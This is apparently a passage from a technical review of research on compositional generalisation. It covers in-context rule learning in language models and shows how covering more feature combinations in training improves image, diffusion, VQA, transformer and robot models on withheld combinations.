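Two studies from 2024 concluded that language models rely heavily on similar examples. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that transformers do addition by drawing on similar sums from training, and that they also rely on similar examples when learning from a prompt. Having a model write out its intermediate steps was not enough to teach it the rule. As a remedy, the paper proposes fine-tuning the model to recite the rule it is using at each step. In *MIRAGE* (2024), which tested tasks that included transforming lists and writing code, models were poor at finding a rule and applying it, but did better when an example in the prompt was similar to the test item.

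The choice of examples still matters in larger, more recent models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this on models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples, drawn either from a set of ten that several rules could explain or from a set of ten that pointed more strongly to a single rule. Accuracy was consistently higher with the second set, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. A learner that searches for a rule should show this pattern, but more informative examples could also help a learner that compares similar cases.

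In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside models. They gave lists of four words from one category, such as birds or sports, to five small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. All five then assigned more probability to other members of the category than to unrelated words. To see how the list changed a model's internal state, the researchers subtracted the state for the last word alone from the state for the same word at the end of the list.

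They tried to predict this change from the average of the four words' initial representations. A single fixed transformation, which strengthens some features and weakens others, reached more than 80% of the best possible score in most layers. It also worked for categories that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. A more flexible method that could adjust to each list did no better. A method that could only rotate the average, without changing the weight of any feature, did much worse.

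These models therefore seem to average the examples and then emphasise generally useful features. That is closer to comparison with a prototype than to choosing a new rule for each list. The evidence covers only familiar categories and examples of a single concept. The best possible score was also modest, because reordering the same four words changed the internal pattern considerably. If a similar mechanism operates when a prompt contains two labels, it could produce the positive rule-ness described earlier without any explicit rule.

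Children who learn enough names that each apply to objects of the same shape come to expect that a new name will also go with a shape. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on artificial data about words and objects. Every model recalled the individual examples with 100% accuracy, but none learned the general pattern that names go with shapes.

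No published study appears to have repeated the partial-exposure test on current language models. Ootani cites Chan and colleagues' version but does not run it. The closest recent experiments use different tasks, mostly on small or older models. Lampinen and colleagues note that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still need study. A repeat should include the zero-shot condition that Chan and colleagues left out.

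## Image and robot tasks, where seeing more combinations helps

Partial exposure widens coverage unevenly, but most studies of images and robots pair every value with progressively more of the others. They usually find that accuracy on withheld combinations rises, as the kernel theory predicts.

### Keeping features apart is not enough

A representation is called disentangled if it keeps features apart, for example with one number for an object's shape and another for its position. Researchers once hoped that networks with such representations would handle new combinations of features. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lost in Latent Space* with networks that generate images.

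Each network had an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which draws an image from the list. In training, the network received two images and an instruction, such as "keep the first image but take the shape from the second". It encoded both images, combined the two lists and drew the result. Since only one feature changed at a time, many networks learned to produce lists in which each number corresponded closely to one feature.

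Montero and colleagues distinguish an easier and a harder way of withholding combinations:

- **Recombination to element** leaves out one complete combination, such as a square of one particular size and rotation in one particular spot. The training set still contains squares that are slightly larger or slightly further to the left. In an earlier study, the group had found that disentangled networks pass this test.
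- **Recombination to range** leaves out every image with a certain pair of values. From dSprites, a set of simple drawings, the researchers removed all squares in the right half of the picture, whatever their size and rotation. Squares still appeared on the left, and hearts and ellipses on the right.

The networks failed the harder test on dSprites and on two other datasets, 3DShapes and MPI3D. When a network had to reproduce a square on the right, it typically drew an ellipse in the correct place.

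Montero and colleagues found that this error began in the encoder, even though the decoder had never drawn a square there and could have been the cause. The encoder's numbers placed the new squares among combinations from its training data, so the decoder drew a familiar shape. This misplacement was clear on dSprites and 3DShapes and smaller on MPI3D.

Networks succeeded only when the training set left out few examples, or when the two features controlled separate parts of the image. An encoder that kept the features apart for familiar combinations did not necessarily recognise them in new ones.

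Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, measure the difficulty of a test by counting how many feature values a withheld combination shares with the most similar combination in training. Suppose the features are size, shape and colour. If the experimenter withholds only certain triples, every test object shares two values with some training object. If the experimenter also withholds pairs, some test objects share only one.

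They trained more than 5,000 image networks on six datasets, keeping the size of the training set and the number of combinations in it constant. In most cases, accuracy rose with the number of shared values. Almost every network had perfect accuracy when the whole combination had appeared in training, and all failed on values that were entirely new. Two studies that withhold the same amount of data can therefore reach different conclusions if one uses test items closer to the training set.

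### A grid with *n* values and *k* partners

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* describes experiments that separate the number of combinations from the number of images. Each of two features has *n* values, and each value appears with *k* values of the other feature in training. The training set therefore covers *nk* cells of the grid and leaves *n*(*n* − *k*) for the test. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, the grid looks like this:

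| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colour 1** | training | training | test | test |
| **Colour 2** | test | training | training | test |
| **Colour 3** | test | test | training | training |
| **Colour 4** | training | test | test | training |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch had to name both features, so each was a distractor for the other. The main datasets were coloured handwritten digits, dSprites, 3DShapes, rendered animals against various backgrounds, and FSprites, a new set of irregular shapes. The researchers chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on the withheld combinations, which nobody could do in practice, so the scores are generous.

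With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks named familiar combinations almost perfectly. On withheld combinations, accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 percentage points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. In this grid, each colour is missing exactly one digit in training, and that digit is always the right answer when that colour appears in the test. The below-chance score therefore suggests that the networks used colour as evidence against the correct digit, much as "circle" counts against "dax" under partial exposure.

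In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one feature. It fell by only 3 points for orientation in FSprites and by 17 for the object's hue in 3DShapes. We would expect this if one feature was easier for the network and influenced its answers about the other.

To test whether more images would help, the researchers set *n* = 3 and *k* = 1 and used four times as many, which meant 30,000 for some datasets and 120,000 for others. Accuracy on withheld combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones.

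The *k* = 1 case is hard because each colour appears with only one shape, as in the cue-conflict condition. A network could therefore name the colour by looking at the shape and never make a mistake in training. Extra images of the same three combinations cannot reveal that error. However, the researchers also found no benefit from adding images with *k* = 2 on MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of real objects.

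With 60,000 coloured digits and *n* = 10, training on more combinations by raising *k* from 4 to 8 increased accuracy on withheld combinations from 66.0% to 95.1%. The same change increased a vision transformer's accuracy from 71.0% to 94.5%.

Raising *n* also helped. In the main comparison, *k* was always *n* − 1, so larger grids also had a larger share of their cells in training. But accuracy tended to rise with *n* even when *k* stayed the same and the share therefore shrank. The share alone is not enough to predict how well a network will do.

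### Representations that add up

The researchers then looked for a property of the representation that would explain the improvement. They call a representation linearly factored if the vector (list of numbers) for a combination is the sum of one vector for each of its values. For the coloured shapes, this means

*r*(green circle) = *r*(green) + *r*(circle).

If every object follows this rule, the three training objects under partial exposure determine the fourth:

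*r*(green circle) = *r*(green diamond) + *r*(purple circle) − *r*(purple diamond).

On the right-hand side, the purple terms cancel and so do the diamond terms, leaving green plus circle. So the fourth corner of the grid is the sum of its two neighbours minus the opposite corner. For example, if the green diamond is at (4, 1), the purple circle at (2, 5) and the purple diamond at (1, 2), then the green circle must be at (5, 4).

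A linear final layer preserves this relationship. Suppose it gives +1 for the green diamond and −1 for each purple object. Its output for the green circle is then 1 + (−1) − (−1) = 1, the correct answer with the full margin. This matches the kernel calculation for a representation without conjunctions, where the purple circle did not hurt performance.

But a model can get every sign right in training and still get a new combination wrong. If the outputs are +1 for the green diamond, −3 for the purple circle and −1 for the purple diamond, the output for the green circle is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which has the wrong sign. Additive representations allow the final layer to produce the right answer but do not guarantee that it will.

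The paper's theorem extends the argument to larger grids. If representations add up, *k* = 2 is enough for a linear layer to name every unseen combination. In the 4 × 4 grid above, the training set does not contain colour 1 with shape 3, but three training combinations lead there:

*r*(1, 3) = *r*(1, 2) − *r*(2, 2) + *r*(2, 3).

Longer chains reach other cells in larger grids. With *k* = 1, no two training combinations share a value, so there are no chains, and even a perfectly additive representation would not determine the unseen cells.

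One step of the published proof needs a small repair. It treats the 2*n* training combinations as 2*n* equations with a single solution for the 2*n* value vectors, but adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. Requiring the vectors for each feature to sum to zero, which the proof establishes elsewhere, removes this ambiguity. The ambiguity doesn't affect the sums for unseen combinations.

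The theorem also assumes that the vectors for different values point in sufficiently independent directions, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of values grows. A more important assumption is that the network already represents unseen combinations additively. Montero and colleagues' encoders did not meet this assumption, because they put new combinations in the wrong place. The theorem therefore shows how little data the final layer needs once the rest of the network generalises, but not that a network trained on two combinations per value will learn an additive representation.

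The experiments suggest that it usually won't. The researchers measured how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the representation when it trained on all combinations, and how much of the variation in the representation a sum of value vectors could explain (*R*²). They describe three phases, which are levels of coverage and not stages in the training of one network:

| Share of combinations in training | Reading features from the representation | Additivity | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
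|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | little | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | reaches 100% | beginning to emerge | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | stays near 100% | *R*² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the representation contains enough information to identify both features, but the network's own final layer, which was trained on only some combinations, often identifies them incorrectly. Additivity and accuracy then rise together as coverage widens. This supports the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not vary additivity while holding coverage constant.

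### What pretrained networks add

Large pretrained networks might already have additive representations. The researchers tested this on DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They left both networks unchanged and used only their representations.

First, they calculated a vector for each value from two combinations containing it, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. Accuracy exceeded 90% for some features, including colour, digit and background, but no network was perfect. CLIP was strongest on colour, while DINOv2, a later version of DINO, was strongest on features such as shape and orientation.

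They then trained a small nonlinear classifier on the representations of some combinations and tested it on the others. These are the results for FSprites:

| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| DINO, large vision transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
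| CLIP, large vision transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but their performance still depended on coverage. Their pretraining data may have included some combinations missing from the classifier's training data, so even their scores at low coverage may not come purely from combining familiar values.

### Drawing new combinations and answering questions about them

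*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reports a similar pattern for image generators. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained small diffusion models on simple drawings and gave them the values to draw, such as a colour and a shape. They used simple image-processing rules to check whether the results were correct.

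One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, with training sets of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, and varied how many shape-colour combinations each set included. At every size, including more combinations raised accuracy, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images and 75% of the combinations, the models drew every withheld combination correctly.

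Another experiment used four or eight shapes and eight or 16 colours, with about 15,000 images each time. Accuracy rose with the number of colours each shape appeared with in training, from about 40% with two colours to between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Four colours per shape covers half of the combinations when there are eight colours, and a quarter when there are 16. As in the grid experiments, the number of colours per shape was a better guide to accuracy than the share of combinations covered alone.

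Most other pairs of features also improved with coverage:

| Pair | Feature measured | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

Every combination had the same number of images, so higher coverage also meant a larger training set, which makes the effect of coverage harder to isolate in these comparisons. Shape and count was the only pair in which neither feature improved. Most of its images contained touching objects, which the scoring program merged into one. The models did draw these images badly, but the low scores do not show whether the models had confused the shapes.

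Seeing more combinations did not teach the models to handle values outside the training range. At 75% coverage of position and size combinations, they drew the right size only 21.8% of the time when the size was outside that range. When only the position was outside it, they got the size right just 8.9% of the time, even though they had seen those sizes in training.

Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues, in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, studied networks that answer questions about pictures of blocks. For each of 29 pairs of values, such as rubber and cylinder, they removed that combination from both the training pictures and the questions. As the training set grew from 25,000 to 560,000 examples, the average accuracy gap between familiar and withheld pairs settled at 5 to 6 percentage points instead of closing.

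The gap was close to zero when the two features had at least 16 possible combinations, but 7 to 14 points when they had six. The training set was the same size, so features with more combinations had fewer examples of each combination. But all the pairs with 16 or more combinations involve colour, which may be easier to combine. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the gaps generally shrank as the number of combinations grew, even when they broke the results down by feature.

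### When wide coverage fails

Wide coverage does not help every network. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations to a string of six letters. One set of operations included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. Another set consisted of six random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with another. "Direct" models were trained only on the final string, while "step-by-step" models were also trained on the string after each operation.

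The researchers put a random 80% of the sequences in the training set and tested the models on the rest. With substitution tables, direct models got none of the withheld sequences right, even when they contained only two operations, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Two substitution tables in a row are equivalent to a third table, so a direct model can learn the result of each sequence as a separate table without learning the two operations. Training on most of the other sequences then doesn't help it with a new one.

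Direct models seemed to do much better with the other operations, because many different sequences have the same effect. For example, sorting the most frequent letter changes nothing, so "find the most frequent letter, then sort" does the same as finding the letter alone. A new test sequence can therefore have the same effect as one seen in training. The accuracy of direct models on sequences of six operations rose from about 0% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training to roughly 80% when all of them did.

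The result depends on which sequences count as equivalent. When Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of inputs, direct models scored 4% on a test set that shared no groups with training. When they required 95% agreement, the models scored 84%, because the test set still contained many sequences that partly matched those in the training set.

**Measuring module coverage.** Pruthi and colleagues also measured how differently the training and test sets use each operation, or module. For position *j* in the sequence, they compare the share of sequences with operation *i* there in the test set, *qᵢⱼ*, with the share in training, *pᵢⱼ*. The average over *k* positions is

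*D* = (1/*k*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *qᵢⱼ* log(*qᵢⱼ* / *pᵢⱼ*).

*D* is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 when the training and test shares match. For example, with one position and two operations, the test shares might be 90% and 10%. Training shares of 50% and 50% then give *D* = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37, using natural logarithms, while training shares of 10% and 90% give about 1.76. If a test operation never appeared in that position in training, *D* is infinite.

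Accuracy fell steadily as *D* rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. A second version of the measure compares pairs of neighbouring operations. With substitution tables, differences in these pairs had little effect on accuracy except in the most extreme cases. Counting the operations or sequences in a training set is therefore an incomplete measure of coverage, because an operation can be common in training but rare in the position where it appears in the test.

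### Robot tasks that cover every pair

Collecting examples for robots is expensive, so the choice of combinations matters. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. A motion planner supplied demonstrations, and a transformer learned to imitate them.

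Each task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. There are 48 possible pairs, so at least 16 tasks are needed to cover them all. One way to choose 16 is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3 and take the button number to be the remainder when the sum of the other two numbers is divided by 4. Every pair then occurs exactly once.

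A robot trained on 16 tasks that covered every pair succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks, while one trained on all 64 tasks succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall. With smaller training sets, the robot generally did better on withheld tasks if it had seen more of their pairs. Every training set included all the objects, containers and buttons, so unfamiliar ones could not explain the failures.

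Wang and colleagues then asked whether robots that failed lacked the necessary movements or chose the wrong ones. They trained a robot on four of 64 tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and button. It did well on those four but succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the others. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, the figure rose to 54.7%. A robot trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse.

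The gain suggests that the first robot had learned usable movements but linked them to the wrong instructions. The extra demonstrations included every test task, so the gain does not measure combinatorial generalisation. Further training on the 16-task set, which leaves most tasks unseen, produced a similar trend.

**Instructions that depend on each other.** Covering pairs matters more when one instruction changes the meaning of another. In a second task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but its instructions named only the second container, so it had to keep that container free when placing the first object. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and second container those tasks covered. With fewer pairs, success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot more often put the first object into the container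 reserved for the second.

Giving the robot only the instruction for its current step is one way to stop irrelevant instructions from interfering. This worked well when the steps were independent, even with sparse coverage. But in the two-container task, it removed information the robot needed, which wider coverage could not replace.

The evidence from human demonstrations is weak. After training on nine of 27 tasks, the robot had a success rate of 12.96% on unseen tasks and 11.67% on familiar ones. The similar rates are consistent with good generalisation, but the robot had barely learned the familiar tasks.

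### Spreading a fixed budget too thinly

All these studies compare coverage at a fixed total number of examples in at least some of their experiments, but the totals differ greatly. The table shows how the number of examples per combination changes with coverage. For the robot, the upper limits arise because Wang and colleagues generated 300 demonstrations for each task and required every training set to use the same total.

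| Task | Total examples | Combinations in training | Examples of each | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming coloured digits | 60,000 | 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 66.0% |
| Naming coloured digits | 60,000 | 80 of 100 | 750 | 95.1% |
| Drawing coloured shapes | about 15,000 | about 8 of 32 | about 1,900 | about 40% |
| Drawing coloured shapes | about 15,000 | 24 of 32 | about 625 | 100% |
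| Three-part robot task | up to 1,200 | 4 of 64 | up to 300 | 0.8% |
| Three-part robot task | up to 1,200 | 8 of 64 | up to 150 | 23.9% |
| Three-part robot task | up to 1,200 | 16 of 64 | up to 75 | 82.3% |

In the image tasks, even the widest coverage left hundreds of examples of each combination, so spreading the data did little harm. The robot had far fewer examples to learn from. If Wang and colleagues divided 1,200 demonstrations evenly among all 64 tasks, each task would have fewer than 19.

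They tested this trade-off directly by comparing the 16-task set with the full set of 64 at several demonstration budgets. At low and medium budgets, the robot did better with 16 tasks, but the difference shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. Once the training set covers every pair, another task mostly repeats pairs the robot has already seen and leaves fewer demonstrations for the tasks it is still learning.

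As in Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments, wider coverage here meant fewer examples of each item, so the result does not show that exhaustive coverage is itself harmful. The comparison also includes only training sets of 16 and 64 tasks, so the best number for a given budget could lie between them.
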